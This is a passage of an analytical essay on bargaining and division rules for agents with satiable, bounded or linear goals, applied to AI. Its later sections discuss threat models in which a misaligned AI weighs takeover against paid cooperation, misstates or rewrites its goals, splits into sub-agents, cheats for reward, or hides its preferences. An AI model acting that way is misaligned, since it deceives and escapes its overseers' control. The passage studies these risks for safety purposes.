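Suppose two agents have 100 units to divide and will get nothing if they fail to agree. Two linear agents get 50 each. Against L, B gets 21.8 units, which give it 89% of its maximum utility. Against L, S gets its full 10 units and L gets 90. If all three bargain together and maximise the product of their gains, S gets 10, B gets 20.7 and L gets 69.3.

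The three-way division is almost the same as the one a prioritarian would reach with a logarithmic priority function, because the division that maximizes the product of gains also maximizes the sum of their logarithms. But bargainers count gains from the disagreement point, while prioritarians count how well off each party ends up. Suppose one linear agent could get 60 of the 100 units without an agreement and another could get none. By bargaining, they would split the remaining 40 equally and end up with 80 and 20. A prioritarian would give them 50 each if she thought they were equally well off without any units and equally good at turning units into well-being.

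### What caution costs

B gets less than half because it has so much to lose if the talks fail. At an even split, B would already have 99.3% of the utility it could ever have, so it would accept at most a 0.06% chance of breakdown to get a fifty-first unit. L would accept a chance of almost 2%, because one more unit would increase what it has by a fiftieth. L can therefore hold out for longer. As units move from B to L, the risk L would accept falls and the risk B would accept rises, until at the Nash solution each would accept a little over 1% for one more unit.

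S is in a stronger bargaining position until it has enough. It would accept a 10% risk of breakdown to get from nine units to ten, while L would accept a risk of only about 1% to get from 90 to 91. S would accept no risk for an eleventh unit.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general version of B's result in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates their finding that replacing one bargainer with someone more risk-averse about every gamble gives the opponent a better deal. S also gets less than a linear agent would in its place, 10 units instead of 50, but S has no use for the other 40.

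Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find it odd that attitudes to risk should matter when the parties agree on a division that involves no risk. One explanation is that each party fears the talks will fail, but Nash's model doesn't include a probability of failure. They also examine a theory of choice that separates an agent's dislike of risk from the value it puts on further units. In that theory, two risk-averse parties divide the stock in the same way however risk-averse they are. Expected utility theory doesn't separate the two, so nobody can tell whether B gets less because it dislikes gambles or because it puts little value on further units.

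Rausser and Simon add that the result depends on how a party feels about breakdown and other outcomes nearly as bad. One bargainer can be more cautious than another about every gamble between better outcomes and still drive a harder bargain against every opponent. Osborne finds that in a simple strategic model where the parties are unsure about each other, one party's greater risk aversion can leave its opponent worse off.

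Caution can also improve a party's terms when the agreement itself is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum 1982) considers agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement would. Suppose B has ten units of its own, and L proposes investing them in a venture that will leave B with nothing if it fails. If the chance of failure is 20%, B will want at least 15.6 units when the venture succeeds, while a linear agent would settle for 12.5. At 30%, B will want 23.3 and the linear agent 14.3. At 40%, no amount is enough for B. Once S has its ten units, it will refuse any chance of losing them, whatever L offers.

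### Unequal power

To represent unequal power, economists drop the condition that equally placed parties gain equally. They raise each party's gain to an exponent that represents its share of the power. If S has a share *a*, the parties maximise

(S's gain)ᵃ × (L's gain)¹⁻ᵃ.

In *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Anbarci and Sun (2012) derive solutions of this kind both from formal conditions and from a game in which the parties take turns making demands. The table shows what each of three agents would get by bargaining alone with L over 100 units.

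| Share of power | S | B | A second linear agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 21.8 | 50 |
| 25% | 10 | 13.6 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 4.1 | 5 |

A linear agent gets a share of the stock equal to its share of the power. The same is true of S until it has ten units, so S needs protection only when its share of the power is smaller than the share of the stock it needs. With 5% of the power, S gets five units, enough to repair half of its cooling system. If half a repair is useless and the parties are willing to draw lots, the same bargain gives S a 50% chance of a full repair. Meeting needs first would guarantee the repair and leave L with 90 units instead of 95.

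A larger stock helps weak parties. With a million units to share, S would need only 1/100,000 of the bargaining power to get everything it can use. But a party with no bargaining power gets nothing, however large the stock is.

If power means the chance of winning a war, as in Alexander's story, S may get less than its odds suggest. A 5% chance of winning 100 units is worth five units to a linear agent but only half a unit to S, which can use only ten. If war destroys nothing and the parties are equally skilled bargainers, S gets 2.75 units. If war would destroy a fifth of the stock, L has enough to lose from fighting that S gets all ten units it can use.

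Being in need can also weaken a bargainer. Suppose an agent, M, values its first ten units as S does, for a total utility of 1, but gains another 0.001 from each later unit. If M and L have equal power and M starts with nothing, M gets ten units out of 100. If M already has ten units and they bargain over another 100, M gets 50 of those. In the first case M can't risk losing the units it needs, while in the second it can hold out as long as L can. As Forethought points out, the result of a Nash bargain can therefore depend on when the parties make it. Need-based weights would instead favour M more when it had nothing.

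Nash's model also assumes that neither party can affect the other without its consent, which excludes threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob agrees, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never been involved. Suppose S has 5% of the power, and L can threaten, without any loss to itself, to do S as much harm as ten units would do it good. S's share then falls from five units to none. Forethought warns that many moral views give harms more weight than benefits, so carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of what a compromise would achieve. Guaranteeing S its ten units would not be enough if L could still demand resources in return for leaving S's hardware alone.

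### Equal shares of the best outcome

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derive a different solution by replacing Nash's requirement that removing unchosen options not change the outcome. They instead require, roughly, that a party never lose when the available outcomes become more favourable to it. Each party then gets the same fraction of the gain it would make from its best feasible outcome, and that fraction is as large as possible. This solution uses the worst-to-best scale but equalises the parties' positions on it instead of adding them up.

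Against L, B gets about 17.5 units under this rule, and both parties reach about 82.5% of their best feasible outcomes. B does worse than under the Nash solution because the rule treats 82.5% of the best feasible outcome as equal success for both parties. S gets 9.1 units, the same as under proportional division with L's claim capped at the size of the estate. A satiable party with equal power therefore gets slightly less than it needs, but the shortfall shrinks as the stock grows.

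The two solutions also respond differently to limits on L. Suppose the parties learn that L can't use more than 80 units. The Nash solution stays the same, because L was going to get only 78.2. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, L's best outcome is now 80, so a given number of units brings L closer to its best outcome, and B's share rises to 26. Someone could defend this as a fair response to L's reduced prospects, but L loses about eight units because its best outcome is now lower, even though it was never going to get its original best outcome.

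### One galaxy out of 20 billion

S's needs take up a tenth of a stock of 100 units, but human needs could take up a far smaller share of the resources in space. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live wonderfully happy lives, on a restored Earth or beyond it, and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Forethought estimates that our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value is linear in resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

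On a linear view, giving up the Milky Way would therefore lose almost no value. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people with common-sense ideals could have that galaxy, while total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, could have all the others. Both groups would think the result nearly as good as it could be. The paper concludes that we should aim to give easily satisfied views the small share they need. If the people with common-sense ideals have a goal like S's, which one galaxy would fully satisfy, the Nash solution would give them the Milky Way even if they had only one 20-billionth of the power.

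This arrangement uses few resources only if the first group has no use for a second galaxy. With 100 units to divide, M settled for ten. If M and L bargained with equal power over a million units, M would get 499,505 of them. Each unit after the tenth adds only 0.001 to M's utility, but together they could add nearly 1,000, while the first ten add 1. So when there is enough to share, satisfying a party with even a weak interest in having more can take a large part of the total.

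An upper limit on value doesn't guarantee that a party will be satisfied with few resources either. Forethought considers views on which the value of the whole universe has a limit. The universe probably extends far beyond anything humans could reach, and other civilisations may already have created enormous value there. Human action would then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose a variant of B has utility 1 − e^(−*x*/10¹²), where *x* counts units devoted to its goal anywhere in the universe, and others have already devoted a trillion. The next hundred units are all worth almost the same to this agent. It would therefore bargain like a linear agent and get 50 of them in a bargain with L, even though its utility is bounded, like B's.

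People are easier to satisfy if their view puts a limit, low enough to approach, on the value of the difference humanity makes. But Forethought argues that such views can still be demanding. Suppose someone adds up good and bad things separately, with the same kind of limit on each, and thinks one star system of common-sense utopia is more than halfway to the limit on goods. One star system of equally bad things is then more than halfway to the limit on bads. If humans settled all 10²² stars within reach and a single star system went badly, the future would achieve less than half of its possible value. This person might need only one galaxy for their own purposes but would also want control over what happened in all the others.

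Two agents with linear views gain little from trade unless one use of resources serves them both. If they are equally powerful, each would rather put all the resources to a joint use than control half of them, provided it values the joint use more than half as much as its own favourite use. Forethought doubts that this will often be possible when both agents want something very specific. In one example, Annie and Bob both value worship but want to worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have similar views, but each could probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with the other.

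### Trading risk before the outcome is known

Linear agents can also offer to bear risks for more cautious ones. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with a different Annie and Bob. Annie's utility is linear, and Bob's is the logarithm of his resources. Each will have 100 units if the total turns out to be large and 10 if it turns out to be small, with equal probability. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small. The last column shows the guaranteed amount that each would value as much as their uncertain prospects.

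| | Large total | Small total | Equally good certain amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Bob's expected holding falls from 55 units to 44, but he is better off by his own standards because he has more when units are scarce.

S and L could make a simpler trade. Suppose each will have 50 units if things go well and five if they go badly, with equal probability. S promises L 40 of its units in the good case, and L promises S all five of its units in the bad case. S will then have ten units either way, and L's expected holding rises from 27.5 to 45. L has agreed to put S's needs first without caring about them. If they had waited to bargain until they knew there were only ten units in total, L would have had no reason to give S anything.

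That is Forethought's main argument for making some agreements early. Its largest example concerns the United States and China before a rapid acceleration in AI progress. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with one. If both have logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share 10,000 units would therefore leave a surplus of 9,800 after giving each side 100 to make up for the lost gamble. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, the surplus falls to about 6,000, and at 99% it is below 900. Neither side knows which way the odds will move, but the surplus shrinks on average as they learn more. Two powers with linear utility would gain nothing from the same agreement unless it also prevented a destructive conflict, because each values an even chance of 10,000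 units at about 5,000.

The promises would be hard to enforce. If the total turned out to be small, L would have to hand over everything it had and would have nothing to gain by keeping its word. Great powers have no higher authority to make them comply. Forethought suggests that they could use AI systems to bind themselves to the terms, jointly build an independent enforcer, or grow in step so that neither could safely cheat. These methods would be largely untested when the parties had to rely on them.

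People might also make early deals they don't understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought still favours allowing some early deals, and considers power-sharing between great powers the most promising kind, though also the hardest to achieve. To limit mistakes, it suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, cancelling deals that were clearly unwise from the start, and preventing anyone from staking more than perhaps 10% of their future claim.

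A cap like that would have protected the Russians who sold because they were short of money. It would also stop S from promising L 40 of its 50 units, even though giving them up would not make S worse off. Whether the cap helps or harms a party therefore depends on whether that party's goal is satiable, and people who have never been rich may not know whether theirs is.

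## How need-based weights reward changing or misstating one's goals

If the terms of a merger depend on the shape of each party's utility function, a party can gain by misreporting that shape, and a party that can rewrite itself can gain by actually changing it. Which misreport benefits a party depends on the weighting rule.

The worst-to-best scale rewards agents that look easy to satisfy. Suppose L shares 100 units with a second linear agent, N. If both are honest, each unit is worth 1/100 to either of them, so every way of dividing the units gives the same total. If N claims that 99 units would satisfy it completely, each of those units counts for 1/99, and N gets all 99. L can reply by claiming that 98 would satisfy it. If they can lie only about the amount that would satisfy them, they will undercut each other until both claim 50, where neither gains by claiming more or less. But N can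 do better by claiming that its goal is a single machine that takes 99 units and is worthless unfinished. If L still claims 50, building the machine and giving L the last unit gives a total of 1.02, while serving L alone gives 1, so N gets its 99 units.

Matching slopes at a poverty line rewards the opposite lie. Under that rule, B gets only 5 units if it is honest but ties with L for every unit if it claims to be linear. Giving priority to the worse off can also reward agents for seeming to gain less well-being from resources. Under leximin, if N claims to need two units of resources for each unit of well-being while L needs one, N gets 66.7 units and L gets 33.3. If N really made itself that inefficient, its well-being would be 33.3 instead of 50. An agent that cared about paperclips and not about its own well-being might accept that loss to get more resources.

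Rules that compare shortfalls reward inflated targets. If L claims 1,000 units under proportional division, S can still get its ten units by claiming 111. But if L then claims 10,000, S has to claim 1,111, and the rule sets no limit on this escalation.

A party can also gain by lying in bargaining. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, shows that a party that knows everyone's preferences can make the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution select any outcome that is better for both parties than no deal. It claims that every other agreement would be worse for it than no deal, so only one agreement remains possible. N could get 99 of the 100 units from L this way. If both parties do this, they usually reach no agreement.

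### A rule that makes honesty pay

Under the *uniform rule*, no single agent can gain by lying, though the rule uses very little information about anyone's goal. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, considers a group that must share a fixed amount of work and pays each member in proportion to the work done. Each member has an ideal amount and likes a share less the further it is from that amount in either direction. If the ideal amounts add up to more than the total work, each member gets their ideal amount or a common cap, whichever is smaller. If they add up to less, each member gets their ideal amount or a common floor, whichever is larger. The cap or floor is set so that the shares add up to the total.

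S's ideal amount is 10 units and L's is all 100, so the cap is 90, and they get 10 and 90. Thomson (2014), in *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences*, points out that when there is too little to go round, the procedure is the one Maimonides recommended for debts, with ideal amounts in place of claims. (S doesn't actually mind having a surplus, so its preferences have a flat top and not a peak. Thomson describes an extension of the rule for such preferences, and it also gives S ten units.)

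S has no reason to lie, because it gets what it wants. L would like more than 90 units, but the cap depends on what remains after S has its 10, so claiming 500 would change nothing. If L claimed 80, it would get 80, and S would have to take the other 20. In larger groups too, when there is too little, an agent below the cap already has its ideal amount, and an agent at the cap can't raise the cap by asking for more.

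Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only one that is efficient, ignores agents' names, and is *strategy-proof*, meaning that an agent never does better by lying, whatever the others report. The result still holds if we replace the condition about names with the condition that nobody ever prefers someone else's share. Thomson reports that, of all the efficient divisions, the uniform one has the smallest gap between the largest and smallest shares, and also the smallest variance. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) replaces strategy-proofness with a weaker condition that excludes only obvious manipulations. The uniform rule is still the only one that meets this condition, is efficient, gives everyone something at least as good as an equal share, and treats subgroups consistently. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric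 constraints*, extends Sprumont's kind of result to problems with further limits on the possible divisions, as long as those limits treat all agents alike. For groups of two to six, efficiency, symmetry and strategy-proofness single out one rule.

To keep reports honest, the uniform rule ignores how much each unit matters. B and L would each like all 100 units, so when all three agents are present, S gets 10 and the other two get 45 each. B would lose only about two percentage points of its maximum utility by giving ten of its units to L, but a rule that took this into account would give B a reason to misreport how much it would lose. The uniform rule also treats S's ten units the same whether they are for a cooling system or for ornaments.

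Lies can also lead to the same division indirectly. Thomson reports that under several rules that equalise some measure of shortfall, including a version of proportional division, the outcome is stable only when everyone gets what the uniform rule would have given them for their true preferences. This result assumes that nobody can claim more than the whole stock. With that limit, the escalation between S and L ends when L claims 100 and S claims 11.1, which gives S 10 and L 90. But S has to know what L will claim to exaggerate by the right amount.

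Even the uniform rule can reward misstated goals if agents can transfer units afterwards. Suppose S, L and N share 100 units. If they are honest, S gets 10 and the others get 45 each. If S claims to want everything, each gets 33.3. S can then keep 10 units and pass 23.3 to L, which ends up with 56.7. L's gain comes entirely from N's share. Thomson notes that under the uniform rule, groups can't gain by coordinating their lies without such transfers.

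Strategy-proofness also takes each agent's goal as given. An agent that judges the future by its present goal gains nothing by adopting another goal just to get a different share, since adopting the goal would affect its share in the same way as falsely reporting it. But someone else may gain by changing the agent's goal. If S's manufacturer upgrades S so that it can use 1,000 units, S will honestly report its new goal and get 50 of the 100 units, which leaves L with 40 fewer than before.

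### One agent or a hundred

The theorems about honesty concern a fixed set of agents, but L may be able to change how many there are. Suppose L replaces itself with 100 sub-agents, each of which wants only one unit's worth of paperclips. Together they would use 100 units just as L would have, so L loses nothing by its own standards. Each sub-agent can truthfully say that one unit would satisfy it.

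On the worst-to-best scale, a unit is now worth 1 to a sub-agent and 0.1 to S. Giving the sub-agents everything scores 100, while giving S its ten units and the sub-agents the rest scores 91, so S gets nothing. The table shows what S gets under several rules when it shares 100 units with L, before and after L divides itself. For rules that require a claim, L's is 100 units.

| Rule | S's share when L is one agent | S's share when L is 100 sub-agents |
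|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities on the worst-to-best scale | 10 | 0 |
| Uniform rule, or constrained equal awards | 10 | 0.99 |
| Nash bargaining, with a veto for every sub-agent | 10 | 0.99 |
| Square-root priority for the worse off | 10 | 0.99 |
| Proportional division | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| Constrained equal losses | 5 | 9.9 |

The figure of 0.99 is an equal share among 101 claimants. For the priority rule, it is based on the assumption that each sub-agent has its own well-being, starts at zero like S, and gains one unit of well-being from its unit of resources.

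L gains nothing by dividing itself under proportional division and loses about five units under equal losses. Creditors could also split their claims. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos 1999) gives the example of a bank that transfers parts of its claim to its subsidiaries. De Frutos proves that proportional division is the only bankruptcy rule under which claimants can never gain by splitting a claim or by merging several. S and L illustrate why. If their claims of 10 and 100 are split into 110 identical claims of one unit each, each claim should get the same amount, 100/110 of a unit. If splitting and merging don't change a claimant's total, S must get ten times this amount and L must get 100 times this amount.

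Creditors can gain by splitting their claims under equal awards and by merging them under equal losses, but not the reverse. When the contested-garment rule is extended to several creditors, they can gain by either method. In one of de Frutos's examples, creditors with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400 share an estate of 400. The creditor claiming 400 gets 125, but would get 175 in total by posing as two creditors with claims of 200 each.

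Proportional division therefore removes the incentive to split, but it is very vulnerable to inflated targets. Capping each claim at the size of the estate limits the inflation but restores that incentive, because L can avoid the cap by splitting into ten agents that claim 100 units each.

S could respond by dividing itself too. If it became 1,000 agents that each wanted a hundredth of a unit, the uniform rule would satisfy them all, for a total of ten units. But this works only if S's goal divides as neatly as L's. A hundred paperclip agents with one unit each can do L's work, but 1,000 agents that each wanted a thousandth of a cooling system might repair nothing. The rules in the table that depend on the number of agents therefore favour goals that can be split into small, independent parts.

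Whether a goal is satiable therefore depends on where one agent ends and another begins. L's utility equals the sum of its sub-agents' utilities if none of them gets more than it can use, so the same system can count as one insatiable agent or as a hundred satiable ones. The boundary may be hard to identify when the agents are software. Shulman and Bostrom remark that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the original.

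### Fixed dates, inspections and harm

One remedy is to judge goals as they stood on some date before the parties announced the rule, and to make agents created after that date share their maker's claim. L's sub-agents would then count as one claimant under the uniform rule. S would get its ten units, and the sub-agents would get 0.9 each. If the date came after the announcement, everyone could change their goals before it arrived. Even with an earlier date, designers who had expected such a rule might have chosen their systems' goals with it in mind.

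A fixed date also ignores honest changes. If S moves to new hardware and needs 15 units to keep it cool, its recorded need is still ten. A fixed date can also be hard on agents that had no part in creating themselves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest as a principle that two minds alike in function and experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. They nevertheless allow that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. They reason that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their production or give up one vote per person.

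Inspecting goals directly would catch some lies. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that gets full access to private hardware, reports only whether it has found a crime, and then discards its memories. Its source code could be open so that all parties could check how it works. They add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Inspection also helps less against genuine changes in goals, since an inspector who examined L's sub-agents would confirm that each really wants only one unit.

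The inspector would have to check whether the sub-agents are separate. Online auctions and votes have a similar problem, because one person can take part under several names. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking whether selected groups of reports all came from different agents, and discarding some of the reports if they did not. If the groups are chosen well, nobody has a reason to use more than one name. In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) think the most promising approaches combine well-designed rules with other techniques.

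Such checks need not catch every division. Under the uniform rule, S still gets its full ten units if L splits into nine agents, and gets less only if L splits into ten or more. With a stock of a million units, L would have to split into about 100,000 agents before S lost anything. But checking names works best when one agent pretends to be many. If L has really become 100 separate programs, they will pass the check unless the parties also decide that a common origin or purpose makes them one claimant.

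If need is based on harm instead of preference, a program that merely wants a paperclip has no need, so L could make a million of them without gaining a claim to anything. S couldn't increase its claim just by wanting more ornaments, either. But L could build 100 minds that would each suffer without a unit. Their needs would be real, and refusing to meet them would punish the minds for what L did. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net, such as a basic income, would soon require limits on the reproduction of digital minds. They also conclude that regulation must prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives.

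The parties could make L support these minds from its own 90 units. Each mind would then get 0.9 units, a tenth less than it needs. S would have to give up all ten of its units to meet their needs in full.

In the older dispute about expensive tastes, Dworkin thought that people who cultivate a taste for plovers' eggs should bear the expense themselves. A fixed date applies much the same idea to agents, which may change their goals afterwards but get no larger share for doing so. Cohen would compensate people for expensive tastes that are merely bad luck. In Dworkin's example, the same person cultivates the taste and lives with it. When L builds successors, L makes the choice and they live with the result, so one can hold L responsible and still regard its successors as unlucky. Making L bear the expense satisfies both views while L still has resources of its own. If L has turned itself into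 its successors, as in the division into 100 sub-agents, any expense the parties impose on L falls on the successors too.

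## Are the goals of AI systems satiable?

The terms of a merger depend on whether its members resemble S, B or L. Nobody can yet read an AI system's final goals from its code, so people have to rely on general arguments about what those goals will probably be and on experiments with current language models.

### One insatiable want among many

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that an advanced AI will probably never have enough to leave humans alone. It will likely have many messy preferences, and if even one is insatiable, the AI will want whatever resources are left. The more preferences it has, the more likely it is that at least one is insatiable. If each of 20 preferences independently had a 90% chance of being satiable, there would be only a 12% chance that all of them were.

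A satiable goal can also create endless demands if the AI wants to be certain of achieving it. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a superintelligence that wants only to paint one car red. It could always use more energy to check that the car was red and to build defences against anyone who might one day paint it blue. S could treat its cooling system in the same way. It would then be a bounded agent that never satiates, like B, rather than an agent like L. If ten units repair the system and leave a 1% risk of breakdown, further precautions can raise S's expected utility by at most 0.01.

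How much an insatiable want matters depends on how fast its returns diminish and on what the AI must risk to serve it. Suppose an agent has the ten units that fully serve its main want, for a utility of 1, and can gamble them on seizing a million units. Consider two ways it might value further units, both of which make it insatiable and its utility unbounded. If it gains another 0.001 from each further unit, as M did in the discussion of bargaining, it will gamble whenever its chance of success is above 0.1%. If it gains only 0.001 × ln(1 + further units), it will gamble only if that chance is at least 98.6%, or about 84% if it could seize 10⁸⁰ units.

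Diminishing returns give less protection if the AI can take everything at almost no risk, which is the case *If Anyone Builds It* warns about. A satiable AI might be dangerous too. It might need a whole galaxy to be satisfied, and would probably start by using up the Earth. It might also see people as a threat, because they could build a rival AI.

The argument from mixed goals assumes that the AI has preferences about the state of the whole world. An agent whose utility function covers only part of the world can maximise it without wanting all resources. A chess program is far better than any human at choosing moves, but it never tries to acquire a bigger computer, because its only options are legal moves. A trading agent's utility could depend on its actions as well as its results. For example, it might receive a utility of 1 for making the most profitable trade when that trade is legal,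 and 1 for making no trade when it isn't. In a merger, agents like these would resemble S, with needs that depend on their assigned jobs.

However, developers may not build such agents. Rewarding a system for the day's profit is much easier than judging whether every trade was legal, and people will want to give more capable systems broader tasks.

### Training AIs that are cheap to pay

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose that developers deliberately train AIs towards B's shape. Their concern is with AIs that turn out *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They want people to be able to pay such AIs to cooperate, whatever the AIs would spend the money on. The utility function they recommend is

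*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and a higher α makes returns diminish faster. B has this function, with units of resources in place of dollars and an α of 0.1, so the AI would never be satiated, though its utility couldn't exceed 1. Economists say that such an agent has *constant absolute risk aversion*, because its wealth doesn't affect which additional gambles it will accept.

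Suppose α is 0.01, so the AI values *x* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*x*), and the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and will otherwise leave it with nothing. However large the universe is, winning it is worth at most 1, so the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI also thinks humans have only a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. An offer of *x* dollars is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), which exceeds 0.5 once *x* reaches $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

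The table shows the smallest offer an AI would prefer to a 50% chance of taking over, depending on the shape of its utility function and how much it trusts the offer.

| The AI's utility | 51% sure of payment | 60% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98% of the universe | 83% of the universe | 56% of the universe |
| Bounded, α = 0.01 | $394 | $180 | $82 |
| Bounded, α = 0.000001 | $3.9 million | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
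| Satiable, rising steadily to its maximum at $1,000 | $981 | $834 | $556 |

If the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, no offer is large enough in any row of the table. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain an AI powerful enough to be almost sure of winning. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal that they were misaligned or do research on how to align their successors.

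With α at 0.01, a bounded AI with a guaranteed $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would still rebel if its chance of success were above 99.97%. But the satiable AI in the table would gain nothing from the universe once it had a guaranteed $1,000.

Making an AI more risk-averse doesn't always make it safer. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It will cooperate if α is 0.01 but steal if α is above about 0.07. The total cost of paying AIs depends on the number of agents, as it did when L divided itself. If copies of an AI care about one another's income as much as their own, one wage is enough for all of them. If they don't, each copy needs its own. To be safe, Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy.

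Critics object that a risk-averse AI might wait until it is almost sure to succeed, whereas a risk-neutral one might rebel early and fail, which would give people much clearer evidence of the danger. Defenders of the proposal reply that the early rebellion might succeed. Critics also worry that an AI might only pretend to be risk-averse during training, or might become too cautious to accept any deal. And if small payments can buy an AI's cooperation, somebody else could buy it too. Defenders reply that developers can build a record of keeping their promises, which a stranger can't match by offering more. For offers above about $500, an AI with an α of 0.01 cares almost entirely about whether the money will arrive.

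That reply makes a further objection harder to answer. An AI close to its maximum utility has little to gain from more wealth but a lot to lose if its wages stop, so it might conclude that the humans who pay those wages are the main risk. Like the AI with the red car, it could then seek control over the world to protect something quite small.

### Satisfying preferences that are already cheap

Thornley and MacAskill want to train a particular attitude into AIs. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* instead considers wants that training may produce by accident. For example, an AI might want a high score from whatever grades its work. Developers could give it one using almost no resources, and if they don't, the AI has a reason to cheat. The essay compares such wants to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone would lie or steal if that were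 the only way to eat.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attaches conditions to the proposal. The preference must take few resources to satisfy, and developers must not have caught the AI behaving dangerously. Satisfying the preference must also not make the AI much less useful or carry a substantial risk of giving it more ambitious misaligned goals.

To find out how much reward is enough, developers would offer the AI real choices during real tasks. They would look for a reward that it values as much as a 99% chance of the best thing they can cheaply provide and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. If the best thing has a utility of 1 and the neutral outcome a utility of 0, this reward has a utility of 0.99. Developers would then give the AI this reward for each task, with a small bonus for good work. If all the AI's unintended wants could be satisfied cheaply, it would have no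 reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success was at least 0.99 times its confidence that the rewards would continue.

An AI with mixed goals is harder to deal with. Suppose 90% of its motivation is for rewards that are easy to provide and 10% is for power. Providing those rewards could leave power as the only thing it still has to work for, although it would also have more to lose if somebody caught it. Redwood Research therefore thinks developers should be fairly confident that nearly all of an AI's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to establish than that some of them are. Preferences that are hard to satisfy can also look easy to satisfy. For example, a high score is easy to give, but the AI might want it as a way of influencing the model that the company will use for its most important work.

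The method may also fail if an AI won't reveal what it wants. In a trial, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 for completing the task. In the other, it rejected both options. A summary of its reasoning suggests that it regarded hidden wants as something it shouldn't have, so its denials are weak evidence about whether it has any.

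### What models choose, and what they work for

Several groups have tried to infer language models' preferences from their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. More capable models gave more consistent answers.

A model may rank an outcome highly without working harder for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that if a model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which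 is no better than chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they were capable of doing better. So far there is little reason to think that the models would bargain for the outcomes they rank highly.

To learn whether a goal is satiable, we need to know how a model values different amounts of the same thing. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this by taking statements used to test models' values and changing one property of each to make three worse versions and three better ones. Across 100 such sets, models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 58.6%. If a model doesn't reliably rank the versions, it makes little sense to ask whether its utility levels off among the best ones.

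In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found that 20 models showed consistent preferences between tasks when they had to perform the ones they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also strongly preferred questions that invited the kind of thing they write when free to write anything. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

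Free writing looks like the sort of preference Redwood Research has in mind, one that would cost little to satisfy. But each choice was a separate trial, so the results don't show whether a model would lose interest after a hundred such questions, or whether it would give up anything else to get another.

### Attitudes to gambles

An agent's choices between gambles are better evidence of the shape of its utility function. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the test can't distinguish from perfect risk neutrality. Most of the newest models behaved like L in this test, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious.

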